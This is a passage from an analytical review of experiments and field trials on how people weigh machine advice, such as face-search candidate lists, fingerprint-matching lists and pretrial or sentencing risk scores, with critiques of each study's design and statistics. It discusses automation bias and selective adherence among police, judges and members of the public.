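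In one search, which tested automation bias, the researchers randomly assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84. In the other, which tested contextual bias, they randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, another as having been in prison when this crime took place, and another as a former member of the US Coast Guard.

| Information shown with the face | Mean similarity rating (1–7) | Share of identifications |
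|---|---|---|
| Score of 98 | 4.21 | 34.5% |
| Score of 90 | 3.58 | 31.8% |
| Score of 84 | 3.20 | 33.6% |
| Similar past crimes | 3.53 | 51.2% |
| In prison at the time | 3.22 | 26.2% |
| Coast Guard service | 3.14 | 22.6% |

The shares exclude people who answered "none of them". In the search with scores, 110 people chose someone, and they split 38, 35 and 37 between the three candidates. The scores changed how similar the faces seemed but had no detectable effect on whom people accused. The supposed criminal record did affect whom they accused. In that search, 84 people chose someone, and 43 of them chose the man with the record.

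The abstract reports that people rated the face with the high score as most like the perpetrator, and the authors conclude that automation bias impeded the simulated searches. The identifications don't support that conclusion, because an investigation goes wrong when an operator puts forward the wrong person, and the score had no visible effect on whom people identified. But the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect. The true share of identifications for the top-scoring candidate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 43%. That range excludes an effect as large as the criminal record's, but not one that would matter across thousands of searches.

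Even the effect on ratings may have arisen because people gave higher ratings to the faces they saw earlier. The researchers shuffled the faces but not the scores, so the candidate with 98 always came first, the one with 90 second and the one with 84 last. To separate the effect of order from the effect of the scores, an experiment would need to show the highest score last some of the time.

The experiment also cannot show that a criminal record is more persuasive than a score. The faces in the search with scores were all white and those in the search with biographies were all Black, while 69% of the participants were white. People find it harder to compare faces of another race, and difficult judgements are more open to influence. Stewart and Kukucka acknowledge this and also suggest that a story may affect people more than a number does. All three scores were high, so some participants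 may have read even a score of 84 as strong support.

Some participants may not have been paying attention. At the end, they were asked which of six statements about the candidates were true, and only 21 of the 149 made fewer than two errors. The researchers had planned to exclude everyone else but kept them after seeing how many had failed. Twenty-two people accused the man who had been in prison during the robbery, which suggests that some had not taken in the description. Inattention usually weakens the effect of whatever people are supposed to notice, so more attentive participants might have followed the scores more, though they might also have compared the faces more carefully.

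Because the perpetrator was never on the list, the experiment couldn't show whether scores help people find him. In a real search, the right person tends to score higher than the wrong ones, so favouring high scores could produce more correct identifications as well as more false ones. There was also no group that saw the faces without scores. About 74% of participants accused someone in the search with scores, but it is unknown how many would have done so without them.

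Stewart and Kukucka argue that their results probably understate the bias, since real systems return closer lookalikes and much longer lists. Only one of their candidates had an average rating for similarity to the suspect above the midpoint of the scale. This is a good reason to repeat the experiment with harder faces, but it isn't evidence of an effect on identifications, which the study did not find. The study is better evidence of contextual bias, and of how readily untrained people will accuse someone on a list, than of automation bias.

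### Fingerprint examiners at work

The best test of how candidate lists affect professionals involved fingerprint examiners. Forensic laboratories search marks from crime scenes with an Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS), which returns a ranked list of prints for an examiner to compare. In *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, Dror and Wertheim (2011) inserted test lists into the normal work of 23 qualified examiners, who did not know they were in a study. Dror and colleagues published a journal article on the main experiment in 2012.

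The main experiment used 160 crime scene marks of medium or low quality, with lists of 10 or 20 candidates. For the same mark, most examiners received a list without the true match, while others received one with it at the top, near the top, near the bottom or at the very bottom. The examiners had to reach a conclusion on every candidate, which produced 55,200 comparisons. The researchers moved only the true match in this experiment, although later accounts, including Stewart and Kukucka's, say they randomised the order of the results. The researchers did scramble whole lists in parts of two follow-up experiments.

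Examiners failed to identify the true match in 27.4% of the comparisons where they could have. The match's position in the list of candidates had no significant effect on the overall miss rate. Examiners missed it 26.2% of the time at the top, 28.3% near the top, 31.3% near the bottom and 26.3% at the very bottom. They spent more time on the same print when it came first, and those who made a quick comparison were more likely to miss the match if it was lower down. This looks like complacency about the less promising candidates. The link between quick comparisons and misses is less certain than the experiment's other results, because the researchers controlled where the print appeared but not how long each examiner spent on it.

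False identifications were rare (49, or 0.09% of comparisons), and most were of prints in the first two places on the list. Thirty-seven came from lists where an examiner had declared more than one match, probably by clicking a button twice, since at most one print on a list could be a true match. The remaining 12 were also concentrated near the top.

Dror and Wertheim attribute this to the prints' position in the list. But AFIS puts the most similar prints first, so the prints at the top may have been the easiest to mistake for the true match. The researchers reply that examiners made some false identifications even when the true match was further down the same list, although an examiner guided only by similarity should have preferred the true match. This doesn't settle the question, because examiners missed more than a quarter of the true matches and judged each candidate separately, so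 someone could overlook the true match and also be fooled by a close lookalike.

In one follow-up experiment, false identifications were again most common near the top of the list, although the analysis combined scrambled and unscrambled lists. Scrambling raised the odds of missing a true match by about 47%, which suggests that the software's ranking had been helping examiners find it. The other follow-up found no such effect on misses. Artificially spreading out the scores had no clear overall effect on missed matches in either experiment, so the examiners seem to have paid more attention to rank than to scores.

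List length made no significant difference to errors in this experiment, unlike in the face studies, perhaps because examiners had to give a conclusion on every print. The searches used a database of only about 3,000 people's prints, and a database of tens of millions will contain much closer lookalikes. Dror and Wertheim cite the wrong identification in the Madrid bombing case, where a search found a print remarkably similar to the one from the investigation. The very low false identification rate in their experiment is therefore a poor guide to national searches.

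### Whether expertise protects against bias

An expert can make fewer mistakes than a novice and still be just as easy to influence. The clearest examples come from experiments on contextual bias. Stewart and Kukucka cite one by Dror and Charlton in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgements after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In another study they cite, by van den Eeden and colleagues, the same misleading information about a mock crime scene affected experienced crime scene investigators and students equally. Some researchers think that expertise can even increase bias, because experts rely more on mental shortcuts.

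This seems to conflict with the mammogram experiment, in which very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions much better than beginners. Signal detection theory can reconcile the two results. Suppose a "same" label lowers everyone's criterion from 0.27 to 0.05, the shift the labels produced in the Maryland study. For someone with a sensitivity of 1.3, close to an ordinary participant's, false matches rise from about 18% to 24%. For an expert with a sensitivity of 3, they rise from about 4% to 6%. The label shifts both people's criteria equally, but it changes fewer of the expert's decisions because fewer of them were close.

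If this is right, expertise reduces the harm from misleading machine results, and testing people for ability is worthwhile even if it doesn't reduce the bias. Professional facial examiners also tend to be more cautious than novices about declaring a match, which should further protect innocent people. But the advantage shrinks when the picture is poor, because sensitivity falls for experts too. It may also shrink with large databases, where the search can find someone who looks very much like the suspect.

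None of the five studies of right and wrong machine answers tested trained facial examiners, so for faces this remains a prediction. Many police searches would not benefit from it anyway. According to a 2023 US Government Accountability Office report that Stewart and Kukucka cite, only 5% of the FBI agents who used face recognition had completed formal training in it, and untrained users at seven federal agencies had run nearly 60,000 searches.

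## Experiments on weighing a machine's recommendation about a person

When software rates a defendant as likely to reoffend, a judge can only weigh the rating against his record, the lawyers' arguments and her own impression of him. She can't test it directly, as a supervisor can test a face match by comparing the two photographs. In experiments on decisions like this, people have mostly followed the machine less than the flight simulator and prescribing studies would suggest. Some researchers think the greater danger is selective adherence, in which people follow advice when it fits what they already believe and disregard it otherwise.

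### Members of the public predicting reoffending

A 2019 experiment by Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi gave members of the public details of arrests and asked them to predict who would reoffend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) report in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, that participants changed their predictions after seeing an algorithm's advice in 7% of cases. Neither feedback about the algorithm's high accuracy nor rewards for correct predictions made a significant difference. The 7% figure may understate how often people deferred to the algorithm when they disagreed with it. If it is a share of all predictions, it includes those where the participant and the algorithm already agreed. If they disagreed in 30% of cases, for example, participants would have changed their predictions in nearly a quarter of the disagreements.

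Green and Chen compared predictions about defendants made by people who saw an algorithm's risk assessment with those made by people who didn't. People who saw it were more accurate, though still significantly less accurate than the algorithm alone. They also made fewer false positives, or wrong predictions that a defendant would reoffend, for both Black and white defendants. But they followed the assessment more closely when it rated a Black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk, so two defendants with the same score could receive different predictions.

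Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, argue that neither experiment could test for automation bias properly. Participants saw no evidence that contradicted the advice, so they never had to choose between the two. Also, no group received the same advice from a human expert, so the effects may have had nothing to do with the adviser being a machine. The second objection matters less than the first for criminal justice. A court deciding whether to adopt a risk score is usually choosing between a score and no score, so the right comparison is with unaided people.

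### A score that contradicts the file

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants acted as members of a school board and chose which of three new teachers to let go. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The format imitates COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts. The researchers told all participants that the scores were 95% accurate, but told some that an algorithm had produced them and others that consultants had. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst evaluation, so participants could not follow both the score and the evaluation.

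The first two experiments involved 1,509 members of the public, who can sit on such boards in the Netherlands. Of those who thought the scores came from an algorithm, 11.1% dismissed the teacher with the lowest score, compared with 10.5% of those who thought the scores came from consultants. About 80% of each group dismissed the teacher with the worst evaluation. Given the margin of error, the share who followed the algorithm could plausibly be from about 8% to 15%, so it is unlikely that people deferred much more to the algorithm than to the consultants.

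The researchers conclude that there was no automation bias, but they defined the term more narrowly than usual. Their test would not detect bias in someone who gives too much weight to a computer's score and just as much to a consultant's. In the Maryland face study, too, labels from a computer and from a person had almost the same effect, and both led people into mistakes. Over-reliance of any kind seems unlikely in the teacher experiments, though, because so few people followed the score. Participants may even have given it too little weight, considering how accurate they believed it to be.

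The second experiment also tested selective adherence among the 792 participants of Dutch descent. For about half of them, the teacher with the lowest score had a common Moroccan surname instead of a Dutch one. The researchers later repeated the whole experiment with 1,345 civil servants, including 1,203 of Dutch descent. The table gives the share of participants who dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher.

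| Participants | Algorithm's score, Dutch name | Algorithm's score, Moroccan name | Consultants' score, Dutch name | Consultants' score, Moroccan name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 10.6% | 11.6% | 6.2% | 12.9% |
| Civil servants | 5.9% | 2.7% | 10.7% | 7.1% |

Across both sources of advice, members of the public dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher 12.3% of the time when she had a Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had a Dutch one. This difference is the study's main evidence for selective adherence, and it is weak. It is statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042), which detects only effects in the predicted direction, but not on the usual two-sided test (p = 0.083). Almost all of it came from people who thought consultants had produced the scores. Among those who thought an algorithm had, the name made a difference of one percentage point. The experiment therefore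 offers hardly any direct evidence that people follow a machine's advice selectively. It also doesn't show that machine advice is free of the problem, because the contrast between the two groups could be due to chance.

The design also cannot rule out that participants were readier to dismiss a Moroccan-Dutch teacher whatever her score, because only the lowest-scoring teacher ever had the Moroccan name. That would be ordinary discrimination, not a change in how much weight they gave the advice. To separate the two, the researchers would have needed a version in which the Moroccan-Dutch teacher scored well.

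The civil servants, by contrast, followed the algorithm's score significantly less often than the consultants' score (4.8% against 8.6%), and they were less likely to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher if her name was Moroccan. They took the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials had relied on an algorithm that used nationality to flag families for investigation, and had wrongly accused many of fraud. A third of the civil servants mentioned the scandal when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms.

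Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination and to faulty algorithms. The 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms followed the two kinds of score about equally often (6.9% and 8.8%), which gives this explanation some support. Alternatively, officials may have wanted to appear fair when answering a survey from a panel linked to the government. Either way, the result is a poor guide to how officials behave when no scandal is in the news.

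A more recent experiment on parole avoids the problem with the names. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) copied criminal histories from real COMPAS data so that each history appeared with a Black and a white defendant and with a man and a woman. Differences in how people treated the copies therefore could not be due to the record. Forty-eight people without legal training granted or refused parole under three conditions: alone, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that they would not favour any group.

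Participants showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than when they worked alone. Adding charts to the balanced recommendations reduced bias only marginally further, so much of the gain may have come from the recommendations themselves. This is hard to reconcile with a strong form of selective adherence, in which people would have followed only the advice that fitted their prejudices. But participants could tell from a chart about ethnic bias what the experiment was about, which may have put them on their guard, as the scandal did the civil servants. The bias figures in the charts were randomly generated, so they could not have helped anyone spot a wrong recommendation. That limits what the study can show about the written warnings that Wisconsin's courts require with risk scores.

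### Police officers and advice that fits their experience

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) reports an experiment with 124 serving Dutch police officers. Each read up to three short scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing), and together they completed 294. In each scenario, the officer chose between two places to intercept the fleeing offender, and a simulated AI system recommended one of them. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place most would prefer. For example, cash machine robbers usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so the place near the motorway fitted professional experience. The system recommended the preferred place to some officers and the alternative to others, with or without a short explanation.

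Officers rated their trust in advice that fitted their experience at about 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and in advice that went against it at about 4.9. Explanations had no significant effect. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers follow recommendations that confirm what they already thought, rather than trusting AI blindly.

The finding about trust is sound enough, although officers who received unexplained advice that fitted their experience also reported somewhat more trust in technology in general, which could explain part of it. The finding about following advice is much less secure, because none of the three hypotheses was about whether officers followed one kind of advice more often than the other. The researchers showed that officers trusted advice more when it fitted their experience, and separately that each extra point of trust went with about 28% higher odds of following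 the advice. Together, these results imply a very small effect. If officers followed advice that did not fit their experience 60% of the time, the extra trust in advice that did fit would raise that to about 62%.

Officers probably followed the welcome advice more often than this suggests, because many would have gone to the expected place anyway. The researchers also collected data from a comparison group of officers who saw no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because they didn't need it to test their hypotheses. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show how many officers the system led to a place they would not otherwise have chosen. It also can't show whether changing their choice was a mistake, because neither place was the right answer. And the officers were judging where an unknown offender would run, which involves none of the stereotypes or loyalties that can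 affect judgments about a named suspect.

In *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, Bashkirova and Krpan (2024) found a similar pattern among psychologists, who trusted and accepted AI triage recommendations more when these agreed with their own judgement. The timing of the advice may matter in both studies, and experiments by Agudo and colleagues suggest that forming a judgement before seeing the advice makes a difference.

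### Serving judges, prosecutors and detectives

Few experiments have tested how serving judges, prosecutors or detectives respond to wrong advice from a machine. The largest recent trial with judges did not measure this. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. The first received JudgeGPT, a chatbot that draws on Pakistani statutes and court rulings, and training in how to use it. The second received the chatbot and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course.

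Judges with the specific training sent the chatbot about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 in the second group. In a district where a typical share of judges had received the chatbot and this training, courts resolved about 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals per resolved case did not rise. The judges mainly asked for help with legal research and writing. The specific training shifted them towards tasks such as improving a text and away from open-ended legal questions, where a wrong answer is harder to spot.

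This is encouraging about productivity, but we can learn little from it about automation bias. Researchers planted errors in a chatbot's answers in the 2025 trial with Pakistani physicians, but nobody did so here, so there is no record of how often judges caught one. The appeal rate is a weak substitute, because a party may not appeal a wrong ruling and may not know that a chatbot supplied the reasoning. Mehmood and colleagues also note that it will take years to find out how many of these decisions higher courts reverse. Planting false answers in real cases would be wrong, but the same judges could have worked through a few mock files with known errors.

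Other recent studies compare judges with language models without showing the judges the models' answers. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and 123 retired judges gave in two fictional cases, and found that the models were more consistent. In *Judge AI* (2026), models followed the law more closely than professional judges, who tended to favour sympathetic defendants even when sympathy was legally irrelevant. These studies suggest where judges and models are likely to disagree, but they don't test whether judges would change their rulings after seeing a model's answer.

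### General deference and selective adherence compared

Suppose that a face search returns a man with an alibi, or a man whom the detective already suspects. General deference and selective adherence differ in how much weight she gives the match in each case. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes the difference precise:

*odds of guilt after the match = odds before × strength of the match*

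The strength of the software's recommendation is how many times more likely it is to pick out a man if he is the culprit than if he isn't. Suppose the true strength is 10. The detective thinks there is an even chance that her suspect did it, and she puts the odds that the man with the alibi did it at 1 to 100.

| How the detective treats the match | Chance of guilt, suspect who fits her hunch | Chance of guilt, man with an alibi |
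|---|---|---|
| Correctly, with a strength of 10 | 91% | 9% |
| General deference: a strength of 100 in both cases | 99% | 50% |
| Selective adherence: a strength of 100 if it fits her view, ignored if not | 99% | 1% |

When the match confirms a detective's hunch, both hypotheses predict that she will be too confident and probably stop looking for other suspects. Their predictions differ when the suspect has a good alibi. Under general deference, the match makes her start to doubt the alibi, whereas under selective adherence she believes the alibi and dismisses the match, even when the match is right. The predictions also differ if the search fails to return her suspect. A deferential detective drops him, which may be an omission error, while a selective one keeps investigating him.

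A detective who weighs everything correctly will also accept the match in one case and reject it in the other, as the first row shows, so acceptance rates alone can't prove selective adherence. The Dutch officers may have reasoned sensibly that advice that agrees with long experience is more likely to be right. This reasoning becomes a bias when people treat the advice as stronger evidence because it agrees with them. Even correct weighting won't protect an innocent man if the hunch rests on a stereotype, because the starting odds are wrong.

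The experiments are fairly strong evidence against general deference when the contradicting evidence is in plain view. Four in five members of the Dutch public sided with a written evaluation over a score they believed to be highly accurate. The evidence for selective adherence is weaker. Green and Chen found it among members of the public, the teacher experiments found a slight, doubtful sign of it in one sample and the reverse in another, and the police study found it in participants' trust. Real judges showed something similar in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders*, where they more often declined software-recommended alternatives to jail when the defendant was Black.

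Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence so far does not suggest over-reliance by judges. They cite a study by Stevenson and Doleac in which the influence of an algorithm's recommendations shrank over time, and they report that judges often override such advice. Neither finding settles whether judges rely too much on algorithms, because judges who often override advice could still be rejecting much of the good advice and accepting much of the bad.

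Students in a flight simulator followed wrong instructions that a gauge contradicted, but people choosing between teachers overruled the score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this is because pilots and doctors are used to reliable automation, while most participants in their teacher experiments had little experience of AI. That may be part of the reason, but the students in Skitka's simulator had no such history. A simpler explanation is that the teacher experiments put the written evaluation in the same table as the score and gave people nothing else to attend to. A detective usually has to find the alibi herself, and may not bother once she has a match, so the flight simulator and prescribing experiments are probably the better guide to her situation.

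General deference and selective adherence both predict that a detective will believe the software's face match over an alibi when the match is a man she already suspects. This is the most dangerous case, but none of these experiments tested it.

### What written scenarios leave out

Most of these experiments used vignettes, short written cases that ask for a decision with no real consequences. It isn't clear how this affects the results. Participants with nothing at stake may follow advice to save effort, but overruling a machine is also easier when nobody can blame you for it. If a judge releases a defendant despite a high risk score and the defendant then attacks someone, there is a record that the judge ignored a warning. Vignettes lack that pressure, so they may understate how often officials defer to a machine that advises caution.

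Vignettes are also tidier than real case files. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that participants in prediction experiments see the same few relevant facts about every defendant, while real judges work from police reports, victims' statements and clinical assessments of varying quality. Someone working from a messy file might rely on a score more than the participants did, or might find support in the file for what she already believed. Small design details can also matter a great deal. In a 2018 study by Dressel and Farid, members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but they learned after each answer whether they had been right. In later studies without that feedback, people did considerably worse.

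Most participants had no professional experience of the kind of decision they were asked to make. Judges and detectives know more, which should help them spot bad advice, but they also hold firmer views, which could make them more likely to accept advice that agrees with them. The two Dutch samples can't show what difference professional experience makes, because one was taken before the scandal and the other after it.

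Vignettes also take only minutes, while both Dutch teams expect that officials could become more deferential after long use of a system that is usually right. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) builds a related idea into a mathematical model, which assumes that a judge follows an algorithm more readily when a larger share of her cases come with its advice. If this assumption is right, an experiment that gives advice in only a few cases will underestimate how readily judges follow the tool when a court adopts it for all cases. The students in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment seem to have become less careful after 140 pairs of faces without a wrong label, which gives some support to the concern about reliable systems.

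## Field studies of risk scores used by judges and police

Field studies examine real decisions, so the judges and police in them can be blamed for what they decide, unlike participants responding to written scenarios. These studies can measure how much a risk score changes decisions, but it is hard to show from them that the score had too much influence.

### The randomised trial in Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of a risk score in real court hearings ran in Dane County, Wisconsin, from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. It tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of American jurisdictions use. The PSA rates a defendant's risk of missing court and risk of arrest for a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and it flags people at higher risk of violence. It uses age, the current charge and criminal history, but not race or sex. A local formula then turns the ratings into a recommendation.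 In Dane County the main choice was between a signature bond, which frees the defendant on a written promise to return, and cash bail, which frees only those who pay.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed 1,891 cases from the first year of a trial in which court staff calculated a risk score for every case but gave the printout to the judge only when the case number was even. They found that providing the score had little overall effect on decisions. About a quarter of defendants got cash bail whether or not the judge saw the score.

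Some decisions shifted in ways that average doesn't show. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) compares the same decisions with the recommendations, including those the court never saw. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Decision agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
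| Cash bail where the formula recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail where the formula recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

The printout made the court harsher with some defendants and more lenient with others, and the two shifts cancelled out. The court's agreement with the recommendation rose by 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way. The court departed from the recommendation in 30% of cases without seeing it and in 24.5% after seeing it, a drop of a little under a fifth.

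The table also shows why agreement rates mislead, since the court agreed with the formula in 70% of the cases in which the score was hidden. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this figure as the rate at which judges followed the score when they received it.

A single court commissioner, Jason Hanson, held "the overwhelming majority" of the hearings in the trial, according to its interim report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020). The large number of cases gives a fairly precise estimate of how the printout affected his decisions, but almost no idea of how much other judges would differ from him.

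Hanson also told the researchers that he got better at guessing the hidden scores as he got used to the system. If those guesses influenced him, the comparison understates the effect of the score. But part of the measured effect may come from the past convictions and missed hearings also listed on the printout. Court staff sometimes searched more databases than the prosecutors did, so the printout could include records the prosecutors had not found. Hanson looked at the record of missed hearings early in his review and paid less attention to the recommendation, which he suspected was not based on evidence. A judge who sets bail after learning that a defendant missed two hearings is responding to evidence, and the trial can't separate that from deference to the score.

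The lawyers received the printout too, and Hanson often asked them to explain why they wanted something different. The score may therefore have influenced him partly through prosecutors who had already adjusted their requests.

### Whether the decisions got better

Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the court gave a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble, or imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The records show the first kind of mistake but not the second, because nobody knows what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

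Randomisation gets around it. The share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond should be the same in both groups, apart from chance. Each of them either got a signature bond, which the records show, or got cash bail unnecessarily. If more of them turn up among the released in one group, fewer must have received unnecessary cash bail there:

*change in unnecessary cash bail = share released without trouble, score hidden − share released without trouble, score shown*

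In Imai and colleagues' counts for new arrests, these shares are 52.4% and 53.1%, so unnecessary cash bail fell by about 0.7 points. The share of cases in which the court released someone who was then arrested again fell from 22.4% to 21.3%. Both changes are well within the range of chance, and Ben-Michael and colleagues conclude that the score did not make decisions more accurate. Following the formula every time would have produced significantly more mistakes about missed hearings and violent crime than leaving the decision to the court, mostly by imposing cash bail on people who did not need it.

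An unchanged error rate is weak evidence that the court gave the score the right weight. If the score changed about one decision in eighteen, it could not have raised or lowered the error rate much. The first year's data also include too few cases to detect a change of a few percentage points.

The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), covers all 30 months. Its summary describes modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the court saw the score and 58% when it did not. New crimes, missed hearings, days in jail and racial fairness did not change significantly.

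The researchers offer two likely reasons. First, the score was not very informative, because people with high scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low ones. Second, they estimate that bail would have changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants.

If the first reason is right, the 13-point drop in signature bonds may itself reflect over-reliance, because a score that barely separates good risks from bad ones deserves little weight. It would be a mild case, with no measurable harm. Hanson did overrate the tool, calling it "the best tool I have" and saying he would be astonished if it had no effect on crime, missed hearings or time in jail.

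In the first year's data, the printout also seemed to make the court more lenient with women at every risk level and stricter with men at high risk, which would be a form of selective adherence. But the figures for women are small. Without the score, 41 of 196 women got cash bail, compared with 33 of 204 with it, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

### The same score without a hearing

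Hanson heard arguments from two lawyers, which may have kept him from relying on the score. A second trial of the PSA, in four Utah counties, tests that idea. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 cases in which judges, working alone from a computer file, made the first bail decision with nobody speaking for the defendant. They had the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, any criminal history they chose to look up and, in half the cases, the score.

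Although these judges had only the police account of the arrest, they deferred to the score no more than Hanson did. Their decisions matched the recommendation in 42% of cases when the score was hidden and 48% when they saw it, a six-point rise almost identical to the one in Wisconsin. They were much harsher than the formula, possibly because they had only the police account. They refused release without cash bail to 80% of the defendants recommended for it when the score was hidden, and to 72% when they saw it.

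The two trials also offer evidence on whether fear of blame leads judges to follow advice. A judge who rejects advice to be cautious has more reason to fear blame for a later crime than one who rejects advice to be lenient. Utah judges rejected lenient advice far more often than cautious advice, but they were about as harsh when they had not seen any advice. In Dane County, the formula was usually harsher than the court, which still rejected 48% of the formula's cash bail recommendations after seeing them. Fear of having ignored a warning was evidently not enough to make Hanson follow most of these recommendations automatically, though it may have contributed to the eight-point rise in cash bail in those cases.

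### Virginia, and judges who override well

Since 2003, Virginia has given judges a risk score at sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but found no detectable drop in imprisonment or reoffending. In the 2019 version of the paper, they reported that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones, but that judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

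This is the opposite of what research on complacency would suggest. But people become complacent after watching a machine get things right, and a sentencing judge rarely sees a risk score proved right. The Virginia result may therefore be weak evidence about users of a face search tool, who see it produce plausible matches every week.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that a defendant's age, marital status, job and race all predicted judges' departures from the Virginia recommendations. Age, marital status and job were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool recommended, while Black defendants got longer ones. Some of these departures can be justified. Scores typically treat youth as a sign of risk, while a judge may see it as a reason for mercy, and both can be right because a sentence depends on more than the risk of reoffending. The racial difference is harder to defend, and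 it is better evidence of selective adherence than most of the laboratory studies provide.

Other judges barely use risk scores. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes judicial resistance to a sentencing tool in Pennsylvania. In Dane County, judges who reviewed bail later in a case could also consult the printout, but few did.

Overriding an algorithm is only useful if the judge does it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) tested this with 62 bail judges whose courts assigned them cases at random. They estimated that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with most of those overrides no better than chance, and that the other 10% did better than the algorithm.

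Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that when Angelova and colleagues added facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, to a statistical model, it became better at predicting the decisions of the good overriders but worse at predicting those of the poor ones. The good overriders were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating features. The poor ones were more likely to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is not a particularly good predictor of misconduct. This fits the idea that human review adds value when the reviewer has relevant information that the machine lacks. But the good overriders were only 10% of 62 judges, or about six people, so these findings about them are tentative.

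The two sets of findings about overrides are compatible because the tools differed in quality. Hanson and the other Dane County commissioners outperformed a crude formula with nine inputs. In simulations by Kleinberg and colleagues, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also review, a machine learning model did much better than judges and could have cut crime by up to 24.7% or detention by up to 41.9%. A court that overrides freely will do well with a poor tool but badly with a good one, unless its judges can tell which cases the tool gets wrong.

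### Larger effects in weaker studies

Some field research finds that scores have more influence than the trials suggest. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a meta-analysis by Viljoen and colleagues of 22 observational studies, in which the odds of incarceration were 37% lower with a risk tool. They call this a small reduction, but if half of defendants would otherwise have been incarcerated, it would cut that share to about 39%.

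More than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts also tend to adopt a score along with other reforms. Dane County introduced the PSA around the time it shortened the wait for a first hearing, began sending text reminders of court dates and made substantial use of citations in place of arrests. A simple before-and-after comparison would have counted the effects of all these changes as effects of the score. Even if a tool leads judges to jail fewer people, that doesn't show that they follow it when it is wrong.

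The clearest sign of heavy deference by judges comes from a 1975 study of bail by Ebbesen and Konecni, in which judges claimed to weigh many factors but seemed to rely almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. If judges still commonly do this, a risk score could have a large indirect effect by changing what prosecutors ask for.

### VioGén and RisCanvi

Spanish police use VioGén to rate how likely a man reported for domestic violence is to attack the same woman again, and the rating helps determine what protection she gets. The system had about 60,000 active cases at any one time, according to *Machine learning for risk assessment in gender-based crime* (2021). Police complete one form for the first assessment and another to track how the risk changes. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (2026) warns that ambiguous or badly timed questions could lead to too low a rating.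 As a safeguard, officers may raise the rating but not lower it.

RisCanvi rates prisoners in Catalonia, where the law requires a risk assessment before anyone's definitive release. Prison professionals supply the information and can overrule the result. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) supports this arrangement by citing recent work that found assessments are most accurate when they follow a fixed structure but let trained staff depart from the model. Model multiplicity means that equally accurate models can rate the same person differently. A prisoner's rating may therefore depend partly on which model the designers chose, which is a good reason for staff not to treat it as a measurement.

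Spanish officials seldom change VioGén or RisCanvi scores. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in its 2022 audit of VioGén that officers left about 95% of ratings unchanged. According to Spanish press reports, staff changed about 3% of RisCanvi results. The table compares these figures with the American trials.

| System | Who decides | Permitted changes | Share of decisions that departed |
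|---|---|---|---|
| PSA, Dane County | Court commissioners, after a hearing | Either direction | 24.5% (30% with the score hidden) |
| PSA, Utah | Judges, from a file | Either direction | 52% (58% with the score hidden) |
| VioGén | Police officers | Upwards only | About 5% |
| RisCanvi | Prison professionals | Staff may overrule the model | About 3% |

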